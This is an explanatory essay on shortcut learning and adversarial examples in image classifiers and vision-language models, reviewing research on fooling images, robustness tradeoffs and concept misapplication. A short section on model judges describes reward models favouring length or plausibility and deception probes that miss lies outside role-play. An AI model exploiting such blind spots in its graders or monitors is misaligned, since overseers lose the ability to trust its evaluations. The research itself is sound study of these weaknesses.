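Carter and colleagues conclude from the retrained networks that the selected pixels contain real statistical patterns, which hold for test pictures as well as training pictures. The evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because a network that had seen the whole picture selected the pixels to preserve its own answer. The choice of pixels can therefore reveal the class even if their colours would not. The random pixels don't have this problem, and networks trained on them still did about five times better than chance.

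The selected pixels also rarely worked for another network. One ResNet18 reached 94.8 per cent accuracy on them, but a second copy, trained from different starting weights, reached only 25.8 per cent on the same pixels. Like the seed experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, this suggests that the training data do not fully determine which patterns a network relies on.

On the larger photographs of ImageNet, the network Inception v3 needed an average of 9 per cent of a picture's pixels to classify it with 90 per cent confidence. Many of these pixels lay near the borders. For a pizza they traced the plate and the table, for a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. A plate is good evidence of pizza in this collection, but a network that relies on it may also classify other round things on tables as pizza.

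### Testing what an explanation suggests

A convincing heatmap can still describe the network badly. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in 2018 by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, which destroys what it learned. Some popular methods still produced nearly the same heatmaps, so those heatmaps could not have depended much on the training. They may just have traced the edges in the picture.

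A related technique, feature visualisation, creates an artificial picture that activates one unit of a network as strongly as possible. The picture is meant to show what the unit detects. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which it shows something else. They added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from these artificial pictures with 99.49 per cent accuracy, and used it to switch a unit's behaviour between the two. A unit could then respond to feathers in photographs while its visualisation showed a donut or the Mona Lisa. When they did this to the whole last layer, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

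Such a network is unlikely to arise by accident, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined ordinary ones. If a visualisation of "cat" explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats do. Instead, the visualisations and photographs took largely different paths through the network. The researchers also proved that nobody can guarantee that feature visualisation is reliable for a network about which nothing else is known. They still consider the technique useful for studying individual units.

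These objections apply to explanations that nobody has checked. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a heatmap to notice that the horse classifier might be relying on the tag, then tested this by removing the tag and adding it to other images. The classifier's answer changed, so their conclusion doesn't depend on the heatmap being right.

Researchers need to test both removing a feature and adding it, because either test alone can miss a feature that the classifier uses. A classifier that follows the rule "F or R" still accepts a rectangle after someone removes its right angles, so a removal test would wrongly suggest that right angles don't matter. But the same classifier rejects the letter Z and accepts it once someone adds right angles by redrawing it as a square spiral. If the rule is "C and F and R", adding right angles to the Z changes nothing, but removing them from a rectangle makes the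 classifier reject it.

An edit can also change more than the researcher intended. Software that adds a leg to a dog may also alter the fur or the lighting, and a network may react to those changes instead. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) guards against this by passing the unaltered pictures through the same image generator as the altered ones, so that both have the same artificial look. People then discarded the failures, keeping about 90 per cent of the pictures with a changed colour or shape but only 36 per cent of those with a changed number of parts.

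### Medical scans

Some of the best-known shortcuts come from medicine. Carter and colleagues cite a cancer classifier that did well on its test images but based its decisions on whether the picture contained a ruler. Dermatologists had put rulers beside the spots they already suspected, so a ruler was good evidence of cancer in that collection but would not help diagnose a patient whom no doctor had yet examined.

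The same problem occurred on a larger scale with chest X-rays for COVID-19. Early in the pandemic, developers often took their positive images from one source and their negative images from another. A network could then separate the classes by anything that differed between the sources, such as the style of the lettering on the film or the cropping of the image. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee showed in 2021 that networks trained on such data were highly accurate on held-out images from the same sources but much less accurate on images from other hospitals. Heatmaps of the networks' predictions often highlighted text markers and the edges of the image instead of the lungs.

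Unlike those networks, which each did one job, newer vision-language models answer questions about any picture, including scans. They are trained on a vast range of images and text, so they may depend less on the quirks of one hospital, but they also learn associations about what a certain kind of picture usually shows. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) edited pictures to contradict these associations, then compared accuracy on the unedited and edited pictures.

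| Type of question | GPT-5, unedited | GPT-5, edited | Claude Sonnet 4, unedited | Claude Sonnet 4, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an object is present | 97.1% | 57.7% | 88.8% | 62.3% |
| Counting | 93.2% | 15.1% | 84.1% | 19.5% |
| Fashion | 67.8% | 44.3% | 55.5% | 42.6% |
| Industry | 72.6% | 85.1% | 77.7% | 67.3% |
| Medical | 60.8% | 31.5% | 47.6% | 41.5% |

On the edited medical pictures, 66 per cent of GPT-5's answers and 57 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4's were the ones that would usually be right for that kind of image. That would be a serious fault in a diagnostic tool, which is meant to notice the unusual. But both models also did poorly on the unedited medical pictures, so some of these errors may have occurred because the models couldn't read the scan and fell back on the usual answer. The counting results are clearer because the models did so well before the edit. GPT-5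 also did better on the edited industrial pictures than on the originals, so the effect isn't universal.

### Familiar things with one part changed

A model that sees a photograph of a dog and answers "four legs" may have counted them, or it may have recognised a dog and recalled that dogs have four. Both methods give the right answer for nearly every dog. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, distinguished the two methods using images of five-legged dogs, three-legged birds and an Adidas-like logo with a fourth stripe. They also altered images of flags, chess positions, game boards and optical illusions.

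The five models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, average accuracy was 17 per cent, and 76 per cent of the answers would have been right for the familiar version. For animal legs, accuracy was 2 per cent. People working under time limits scored between about 45 and 96 per cent on the whole test.

Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the output of the model's image-processing component. The probe could tell different numbers of legs apart with 95 per cent accuracy, so poor image processing doesn't explain these results. The information had entered the model but had little influence on the answer, as with the unused features in Hermann and Lampinen's networks.

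Experiments that changed the rest of the picture support the same explanation. When Vo and colleagues removed the background, accuracy rose from 17 to 38 per cent and the share of familiar answers fell from 76 to 35 per cent. When they wrote the subject's name on the picture, accuracy fell by two to six points. Asking the models to check their work or to rely only on the image helped little.

Memory of famous objects isn't the only cause. For one part of the test, the researchers invented grids of dots or tally marks in which one cell broke the pattern. Average accuracy on that cell was 22 per cent, and more than half of the wrong answers fit the pattern of the surrounding cells.

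Alam (2026), in *Beyond Perception Errors*, varied the rules instead of the pictures. He showed 14 models the finished boards of four strategy games and asked about each board under both the standard rules and inverse rules. The models were consistently more accurate under the standard rules. Since the boards were identical, difficulty in seeing them can't explain the difference.

Newer models do better on altered pictures, but the improvement varies widely. *Seed2.0*, ByteDance's announcement of a family of models that was out by February 2026, gives scores on Vo and colleagues' test and on CountBench, an ordinary counting test.

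| Model | Altered familiar pictures | CountBench |
|---|---|---|
| Seed2.0 Pro | 77.4 | 95.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.6 | 97.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.0 | 91.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.4 | 90.3 |

The four models score within seven points of each other on CountBench, the ordinary test, but differ by up to 56 points on the altered pictures, so someone choosing between them by CountBench alone would have missed the larger difference. Seed2.0 Pro's score shows that the weakness isn't inherent to this type of model, but we can't tell from it whether the model learned to count more carefully in general or to expect altered pictures.

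*Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 235 questions that people find easy. GPT-5.5 answered 59 per cent of the questions about pictures correctly, compared with 38 per cent for GPT-5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 67 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Counting objects in pictures remained hard. The best model got 57 per cent of the counting questions right, though there were only 21 of them. Students had chosen the benchmark's questions in October 2025 because the models of the time got them wrong, so the scores are lower than they would be on a typical set of easy questions.

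Models improved so quickly between generations that those released since then have probably narrowed the gap further. Researchers are still building tests for it, including *HoloCount* (2026), which has pictures such as a lobster with one claw. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* argues that a few examples in the prompt can help, which Vo and colleagues had not found with the older models.

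### Defining a concept and misapplying it

Unlike picture classifiers, language models can state the definition of a concept, but they may still misapply it. A model might define a rectangle correctly, then accept an L-shape as one. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages in the Russian story. In one of their examples, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote a line that didn't fit it, and then correctly classified the line as not rhyming.

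The paper starts by arguing that a short exam can test whether a person understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in only a limited number of ways. It calls a set of questions a keystone if anyone who answers all of them correctly must have the right interpretation of the concept, and no smaller part of the set would be enough to show this.

Whether a set of examples is a keystone depends on which rules the learner might follow. The rectangle and its three near misses form a keystone for a learner that considers only monotone rules, but a learner that might follow any of the 256 rules could pass the same test with any of 16 of them. An exam designed for people is therefore a valid test of a language model only if the model's possible misunderstandings are the same as people's.

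Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven large language models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. The models then had to say whether examples fitted the concept, write examples of their own, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. On concepts they had defined correctly, the models still failed an average of 40 per cent of the writing tasks, 40 per cent of the editing tasks and about 27 per cent of the classification tasks. The paper calls this failure rate the potemkin rate. It gives the rate for classification as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate on that task, so that 1 corresponds to guessing.

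In another test, the models wrote an example of a concept and then judged in a separate conversation whether it fit the concept. Their inconsistency ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o, where 0 means perfect consistency and 1 means guessing. Some models therefore applied different standards on different occasions, rather than having a stable but wrong idea of the concept.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that Mancoridis and colleagues did not measure how often people fail the same tasks. This is the most serious objection, because their paper claims that no human would show this combination of right and wrong answers, and supports the claim only with selected examples. The post also questions the psychology material, which consisted of 40 Reddit posts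 labelled by behavioural scientists. Whether a Reddit post shows a particular bias can be debatable, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable disagreements.

The post is right to complain that doubling makes the classification rates look worse. But the post also halves the rates for writing and editing, which the paper had not doubled, so its corrected figures for them are too low. A 40 per cent failure rate after a correct definition is high, even without a human rate to compare it with.

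The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about models from late 2026. The argument about exams doesn't depend on the rates, because a model can produce a correct definition without using it to classify anything.

### Models that grade other models

Developers increasingly use models to judge the outputs of other models. A reward model, for example, scores another model's answers during training, which then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Such a judge is a classifier or something close to it, and "a good answer" is even harder to define than "horse". If the better answers in its training data were usually longer, length would be a separating feature, and the judge could be accurate on similar data without relying much on whether an answer was true.

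Probes that detect deception from a model's internal activity have the same problem. If all the deceptive examples used to train a probe came from role-playing games and all the honest ones came from ordinary questions, the probe could separate them perfectly by detecting role-play. It would then miss a lie told in answer to an ordinary question.

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports a surface cue of this type, the plausibility of an explanation, in judges that handle both pictures and text. The study covers 14 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna. Correct answers often come with plausible explanations, so a judge can do well by rewarding plausibility as long as the two occur together.

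*Blind-Spots-Bench* also depended on Gemini 3 Flash to grade every answer. Santelmo and colleagues gave it a reference solution for each question, with common mistakes noted, and let it run code to check things like the length of a string. On more than 100 answers, it agreed with human graders 96.6 per cent of the time for text and 90.9 per cent for generated pictures. They found no substantial sign that it favoured models from Google, its developer, and it wrongly accepted answers from other companies' models more often than answers from Google's.

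## How missing properties let inputs fool a network

One way to fool a network is to give it an input that keeps the features it uses but changes what it ignores. The square spiral, for example, fools a network that relies only on right angles.

A second way to construct a fooling input is to change the features the network uses while keeping the drawing an example of the concept. This can't make this network reject a rectangle, because a drawing that loses a right angle is no longer a rectangle. It also can't work against any of the 64 rules that fit the rectangles and triangles, since each of them accepts every drawing with all three properties. In this simple setting, a network rejects a rectangle only if it uses a feature outside the definition. For example, if every rectangle in the collection stood upright, the network might rely on the share of exactly horizontal and vertical strokes.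 Tilting a rectangle by ten degrees would then remove that feature, and the network would reject a drawing that people still call a rectangle.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) point out in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that one fooling input can fit both descriptions. If we change a rectangle into the spiral, the correct answer changes from "yes" to "no", but the network still answers "yes". If we start from the letter Z instead, the network's answer changes from "no" to "yes", although the correct answer is still "no". The two constructions become separate problems if the change has to be small, because a fooling input may be close to one kind of starting picture and far from the other.

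### Fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues made their fooling images in three ways. Two of them imitate evolution. A program starts with random pictures, alters one at random and runs the network on the result. If the altered picture scores higher for some class than any earlier picture, the program keeps it as the best for that class and goes on altering it. One version changes pixels separately, which produces static. The other changes a formula that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which produces regular patterns. The third way uses the gradient to adjust the pixels instead of the network's weights.

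One network misclassified only 0.94 per cent of MNIST digits, yet fewer than 50 rounds of evolution produced pictures that looked nothing like digits and that it classified as digits with 99.99 per cent confidence. AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 rounds, its median confidence over the 1,000 classes was about 22 per cent, although it was at least 99 per cent confident for 45 of them. With regular patterns, the median was 88 per cent after only 5,000 rounds.

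AlexNet had no "none of these" output, but it could have spread its confidence over many classes. The earlier linear classifier helps to explain why a network may not do this. It gives the training example (3, 1) a logit of 10. The input (30, 10) is ten times as far from the boundary between the classes, so it gets a logit of 100. The classifier is therefore even more confident about this input, although it is unlike anything in the training data. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in deep networks. Training places a boundary between the classes, and each class gets all the space on its side, including large regions that contain no examples.

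The regular patterns often included something typical of the class. The "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, the "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Many patterns repeated such an element, and erasing some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. Extra buttons should have made a network less confident if it checked the overall structure of a remote control, so the effect of erasing copies is good evidence of partial learning. The static is harder to interpret because nobody can name the features in it.

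Several networks shared some of these features. When the researchers trained a second ImageNet network that differed only in its random starting weights, the two networks agreed on the label of about 64 per cent of the patterns made to fool one of them. Both were at least 99 per cent confident about only 6 per cent of the patterns. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, agreed on about 20 per cent.

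The researchers also tried retraining networks with the fooling images in a class of their own. On MNIST, even after 15 rounds of this, evolution still produced new images that the network classified with 99.99 per cent confidence. On ImageNet, the median confidence in new fooling images fell from 88 to 12 per cent. However, the retrained network also assigned 45 of 70 recognisable pictures to the fooling class. People had made these pictures with the same kind of formula, so the network had apparently learned to detect the style of the patterns.

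### Different pictures with the same output

Jacobsen and colleagues made pictures that look almost natural by changing what a network ignores. They built a network that turns each picture into a list of numbers without losing information, so it can run backwards and recover the picture exactly. For ImageNet, 1,000 of these numbers are the class logits, and the network ignores the rest when it classifies the picture.

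The researchers combined the logits from one picture with the network's remaining outputs from a second picture, then ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second picture, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as it gave the first. The network's error rate on ordinary photographs was 29.5 per cent, similar to that of standard designs at the time. A gradient search achieved nearly the same effect with an ordinary ResNet-152, so the weakness isn't specific to networks that can run backwards.

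Any classifier should ignore much of each picture, such as the lighting, but this one also ignored numbers that captured what people would use to recognise the object. The researchers trained a second classifier on the ignored numbers alone, and it was even more accurate than the original. They blame "narrow learning", in which a classifier relies on a few highly predictive features because the usual loss does not reward accounting for the rest. This explanation fits the earlier experiments on fading gradients.

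They also tested this cause directly by adding one pixel near the left edge of each MNIST training picture. The pixel's position revealed the digit. The networks made no errors on the training pictures. Without the extra pixel, a ResNet misclassified 74 per cent of the test pictures and the reversible network 57 per cent, although the digits were as clear as before. Partial learning can therefore also produce the second kind of fooling, in which a tiny change leaves the concept intact. This happens when the feature the network learned is easy to remove.

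### When resisting one kind of fooling invites the other

Developers often try to stop small changes to a picture from changing a network's answer. One method, adversarial training, adds altered pictures to the training data with their original labels. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, show that this can make it easier to fool a network in the opposite way, by changing what the picture shows without changing the network's answer.

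Let ε\*(x) be the size of the smallest change that turns the picture x into a picture of another class. If the network gives the same answer for every change up to some ε larger than ε\*(x), it must misclassify that nearby picture. If ε is smaller, the network may still misclassify a picture that is further from x but shows the same thing. A single ε can avoid both errors only if the distance between pictures matches people's judgement of what they show. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because with it we could classify any picture by finding the nearest labelled example.

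To test this on MNIST, they wrote a program that turns one digit into another by changing few pixels. It finds a similar training picture of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and copies over some of the pixels that differ. Forty judges then labelled the results. For 55 of 100 pictures, at least 70 per cent of the judges agreed on a new digit. The successful changes affected about 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

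An ordinary network agreed with people on 80 per cent of the pictures whose digit had changed. Five networks designed to resist small changes agreed on only 27 to 58 per cent. In a second test, each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The ordinary network agreed with people on 51 per cent of the pictures whose digit had changed, and the other five on 8 to 27 per cent. Some of these changes were larger than the networks were designed to withstand, so not every error contradicts the designers' claims.

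One network's developers had proved that it would keep the correct original label for at least 87 per cent of test pictures under any brightness change of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 altered pictures, it gave the original label 96 per cent of the time but agreed with people only 63 per cent. On 50 pictures that one of the researchers had altered by hand, it agreed with people 12 per cent of the time. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the right label never changes within the limit. Similarly, the rectangle classifier's robustness of 2 meant that it accepted every near miss.

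Such networks still do well on ordinary test digits because some features in MNIST are both predictive and very hard to disturb. For example, a high number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8, even when brightness changes by 0.4. Having many bright pixels doesn't make something an 8, so this is another shortcut.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) had already reported that networks trained to resist small changes were easier to fool by changing an image's content. The evidence comes mainly from MNIST, the only vision task on which networks could resist relatively large changes at the time. But the conflict also arises at milder settings. Tramèr and colleagues found that even training against brightness changes below 0.1 made networks worse than an ordinary one at detecting that the digit had changed.

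### Predictive but fragile features

The planted pixel was artificial, but Ilyas and colleagues argue that ordinary photographs contain many features like it. They call a useful feature f robustly useful if it still correlates with the label when an attacker changes each picture in the worst permitted way. With labels y of +1 or −1, this means that

E[min y·f(x + δ)] > 0, with the minimum over all permitted changes δ.

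Non-robust features are those that help a network classify ordinary pictures, but that a small change to the picture can make indicate the wrong class.

To find out whether adversarial changes use such features, the researchers built a training set that looks mislabelled. They might take a picture of a dog, choose a new class at random, such as "cat", and alter the picture slightly until a trained network classified it as a cat. They then labelled it "cat", although people would still see a dog. In a second version, the original class determined the new label, so every picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". The researchers trained new networks only on these altered pictures and tested them on ordinary photographs with correct labels. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*.

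| Training labels | CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues | Part of ImageNet, Ilyas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95.3% | 94.1% | 96.6% |
| Random new class | 63.3% | 62.0% | 87.9% |
| New class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 33.4% | 64.4% |

If the alterations had been meaningless noise, the networks would have scored about 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. A network that learned what dogs look like from the training set in the last row would label real dogs as cats, yet the networks trained on it still did far better than chance. Gabriel Goh showed that alterations in the random version can carry a little information from robust features. The version in the last row helps with this objection because its robust features point to the wrong class.

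Ilyas and colleagues also use these features to explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. If both networks learned the same fragile features, the same alteration should fool both. They compared five network designs, and the ones that learned most from the relabelled pictures were also the easiest to fool with examples made for the original network.

Fragile features are shortcuts, since they fail on altered pictures. But a network that has learned every property of the concept can still rely on them. Suppose the visible shape of an object contributes 4 to the logit and fragile patterns contribute 6. The network uses the shape correctly, but because it also uses the patterns, an attacker who reverses them changes the logit from 10 to −2.

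Removing fragile features from the training data gives a network only limited robustness. Ilyas and colleagues made a training set that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network, and ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust network. But Crawford and colleagues found that when each colour value could change by 3 levels out of 255, a network trained this way was right on 42 per cent of test pictures, compared with 83 per cent for the adversarially trained one. At 8 levels, the figures were 2 and 62 per cent. The new network had apparently found other fragile features in the cleaned pictures.

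### What people notice

People can sometimes predict a network's mistakes. Buckner describes experiments by Zhou and Firestone (2019) in which people looked at adversarial images and chose the label they thought a computer would give. They did well above chance on most of the images.

This result suggests that people notice some of the features the network uses. It doesn't show that they see the object named by the network's label, because choosing from a few labels is easier than naming an object unaided. Nguyen and colleagues similarly observe that people who learn the label of a fooling image can often work out why the network chose it. For example, a person may notice a baseball's red stitching in an image without thinking the image shows a baseball. These findings support partial learning as an explanation of fooling images, but they offer little evidence about alterations too faint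 for people to see.

Buckner asks whether faint patterns that really do predict the class are as good a basis for prediction as the features people find natural. Some may be artefacts of how people collected or processed the data, like the source tags on the horse photographs. Buckner argues that deep learning needs a theory of artefacts to help decide which patterns are artefacts. The relabelling experiment can't settle the question because its test pictures came from the same collections as its training pictures, so a network that had learned source tags would also do well. Pictures collected in a different way would be more informative.

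### Many small changes at once

According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014 that networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave almost linearly and have very many inputs. This older explanation doesn't depend on which features a network has learned.

A linear classifier shows how this works. If its logit is Σ wᵢxᵢ and every input changes by ε in the most harmful direction, the logit falls by

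ε Σ |wᵢ|.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Suppose each weight is 0.01 in size and each value can change by one level out of 255. The logit can then fall by about 5.9, enough to turn 99 per cent confidence into a wrong answer. If the changes have random directions, they mostly cancel out, and the logit typically moves by only about 0.015. This may be why networks tolerate random noise but not a deliberate change of the same size.

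Near-linearity can't be the whole explanation, because the weights a network learns in training also matter a great deal. Crawford and colleagues trained two networks with the same design on the same photographs, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. When colour values could change by up to 8 levels, the first was right on 0.7 per cent of test pictures and the second on 61.6 per cent.

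### Errors close to almost every point

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) used a task in which every input has one definite correct label. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions that lies on one of two spheres with the same centre, one with a radius of 1 and the other with a radius of 1.3. The network has to identify which sphere the point is on. The answer depends only on the sum of the 500 squared coordinates, which is 1 on the inner sphere and 1.69 on the outer one.

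A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million test points. But searches along the inner sphere, each starting from a random point, found an error at an average distance of only 0.18. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

A simpler network shows how a classifier can be this accurate even though its rule is badly wrong. It computes a weighted sum of squares, Σ αᵢzᵢ², where the zᵢ are a point's coordinates after a rotation, and classifies the point as "outer" if the sum exceeds 1. This rule is perfect only if every weight αᵢ is between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 20 million test points, yet more than 300 of its 500 weights were outside that range. For a typical point, the weights that are too high offset those that are too low. The network misclassifies a point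 that has most of its length in a direction whose weight is too high, but random sampling practically never produces such a point.

The network can even ignore most of the coordinates. Gilmer and colleagues calculate that with 2,000 dimensions, a rule can leave out 62 per cent of them, adding up the squares of only the other 760, and still have an error rate below one in a billion. This sum is about 0.38 on the inner sphere and 0.64 on the outer one, and it varies so little from point to point that a threshold of 0.48 separates the spheres almost perfectly.

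Both constructions work against this rule. We can take a typical inner point and scale up its ignored coordinates until it lies on the outer sphere, and the rule still classifies it as inner. We can also keep the point on the inner sphere but shrink its ignored coordinates and scale up the others. Moving it about 0.1 along the sphere this way raises the partial sum above 0.48, and the rule wrongly classifies it as outer. The rule uses only properties that belong to the concept, so partial learning alone is enough to cause errors after small changes. This couldn't happen with the rectangles because their properties are all-or-nothing, whereas here each coordinate adds a little to a total.

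However, Gilmer and colleagues' main theorem doesn't require a network to ignore anything. On an ordinary globe, a cap around the North Pole that covers 1 per cent of the surface is far from most places. In 500 dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to the equator, so a cap with 1 per cent of the surface comes within about 0.1 of it. If the errors make up a share μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly

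Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A cap is the shape that keeps the errors as far away as possible, so errors spread out in any other way are even closer. An error rate of one in ten million still allows an average distance of only about 0.23. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) uses the same geometry to show that almost every point on such a sphere is a short step from any set that isn't too small.

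On the spheres, then, any errors are enough to cause the vulnerability, whatever produced them. It can be avoided, because the simpler network learned a perfect rule when it had unlimited training points. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that makes almost no errors on the spheres, even under attack. But ordinary training doesn't necessarily preserve a perfect rule. When Gilmer and colleagues started the simpler network with a perfect rule and continued training, the average loss fell, but within 1,000 steps they could find adversarial examples.

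The theorem explains less about real pictures. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors for MNIST that covered 1 per cent of the digits but lay at an average distance of 6.59 from them. For a real network with an error rate of 0.7 per cent, the average distance from the digits to the nearest error was only 1.3. The geometry of the digits would therefore allow a network with that error rate to be much more robust. Theoretical results also depend on what is assumed about the data. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) cites a proof that even perfect classifiers can have unavoidable adversarial examples, and another that they are avoidable if each class occupies a small enough region.

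### Classes that include too much

More recently, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) proposed a theory that links fooling images to small adversarial changes, in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They studied the set of all pictures that a network assigns to a class with more than 90 per cent confidence. They sampled from this set by starting from static and following the gradient, much as Nguyen and colleagues did, then estimated how many independent directions the samples varied in.

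CIFAR-10 pictures have 3,072 colour values. A standard network's samples from one class varied in about 3,060 directions, while real photographs of the class varied in about 10 by the same measure. Similarly, the digit classifier needed only three white pixels and left the other 253 free. If a class extends in nearly every direction, most pictures will be close to it, including pictures of other things. In the paper's simplified model, the squared distance from a random picture to a class falls from about 500 to about 50 as the class expands to fill every direction.

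In a comparison of 18 networks, the more robust ones had classes that varied in fewer directions, but even the most robust still had about 250. For the best of these networks, a few classes were narrow enough that their samples looked like horses, dogs or deer, while nearly all the other samples looked like noise. The vision-language model CLIP had the same problem. The pictures it matched closely with "a photo of a bedroom" varied in about as many directions as those it matched with a string of random letters.

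These results support the idea that networks require too little of each class, but they don't prove that this causes adversarial examples. The number of directions and the distance to the class are also not independent, because the search starts from static, which varies in every direction, and stops as soon as the confidence passes 90 per cent. If the search has to change the static very little, the samples will keep most of its variety.

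The comparison also shows that networks have become more robust. A standard network that classified 95 per cent of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly got none right when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 levels. One of the most robust networks got 71 per cent right, though stronger attacks might lower that figure. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that, after more than a decade of work, networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision.

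### Causes other than partial learning

Partial learning is a good explanation for fooling images with recognisable parts, pictures whose content changes while the output stays the same, and the planted pixel. It is harder to use it to explain why small changes to ordinary photographs fool a network. Some of these changes use fragile features that the network relies on in addition to the concept, and others may not use any pattern in the data.

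One possible cause is how a network stores its features. Networks often have more features to represent than internal numbers to store them in, so features share numbers, which researchers call superposition. Suppose a network stores the evidence for four classes, A to D, in two numbers, a − c and b − d. It scores class A by the first number and class B by the second. If the evidence is 1 for A, 0.8 for B and 0 for the others, the network correctly chooses A. Adding 0.3 of evidence for C lowers A's score to 0.7, below B's 0.8, so the network chooses B even though A still has the most evidence.

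Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small networks on a task of this kind. The input changes that an attack found closely matched those predicted from the overlap between features. When a network had as many internal numbers as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Missing properties can't explain this difference, because the networks were trained on the same task and differed only in how many internal numbers they had.

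The effect was weaker in image classifiers whose final layer received more numbers. For CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of an attack was 0.89 when that layer received two numbers, but 0.16 when it received ten. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't the only cause. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that it might be the main cause. They report that adversarial training changes the amount of superposition in a ResNet18 as well as in small networks.

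Other adversarial examples seem to exploit quirks of a single network. Crawford and colleagues made adversarial examples for one network and tested them on four copies trained from different random seeds. If the copies' answers hardly changed, they called the example an "adversarial bug". About 64 per cent of the successful examples were bugs when colour values could change by only one level, but only 0.2 per cent were when the values could change by 8 levels. The smallest changes therefore often exploit quirks of one network, while larger ones mostly use features that several copies have learned.

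This method assumes that the copies learn the same predictive features, but the seed experiments by D'Amour and colleagues give some reason to doubt this. A feature that only one copy had learned would look like a bug. To check, Crawford and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment with examples designed to fool one network but not the copies. New networks trained on these pictures scored 11.3 per cent with random labels and 7.8 per cent with fixed ones, about as well as guessing. The alterations apparently contained almost nothing useful for recognising real photographs.

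## Training methods that add the missing properties

A network trained only on rectangles and triangles can't learn that a rectangle must be closed, so any remedy has to add information that the training set lacks. A developer can add better examples, build in a model of how the pictures are produced, or specify which features the network should not use. The developer can also give the classifier the option of returning no label.

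### Better negative examples

Patrick Winston's 1970 MIT thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, describes a program that learned concepts such as "arch" from descriptions of toy blocks. A teacher first showed it an arch made of two upright blocks with a third lying across them. The next example was a near miss, identical except that the uprights touched, and the teacher said that it wasn't an arch. The program concluded that the uprights must not touch. Another near miss, with the top block on the ground, taught it that the uprights must support the top block. If one example had combined both faults, the program couldn't have known which one mattered. Murdock (1997), summarizing the thesis, concludes that well-chosen positive and negative examples are enough to teach a concept. But the teacher has to know every property of the concept, because the program learns only the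 conditions that the teacher illustrates.

Researchers now make similar examples by editing real ones. A contrast set is a group of test examples edited slightly, usually to change the correct label. Edited examples used for training are often called counterfactual examples.

If we open a gap in a rectangle and label the result "not a rectangle", a network can learn that closedness matters. Tilting a rectangle doesn't change its correct label, so a network can learn from tilted examples that orientation doesn't matter. An edit that keeps the label can push a network towards another feature only if that feature already separates the classes. Such edits could never teach the network to check closedness (C), because triangles are closed too. Near misses, such as the rectangle with a gap, can teach this, and they helped the welfare networks in the same way.

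*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tests a method that finds useful edits automatically. In one dataset, each picture contains a small red square, and the classifier has to label the square as bright or dark. The background's brightness matched the square's in 98 per cent of the training pictures. After ordinary training, a network averaged 51.1 per cent accuracy across the four combinations of square and background brightness. Its accuracy on the worst combination, called worst-group accuracy, was 1.8 per cent.

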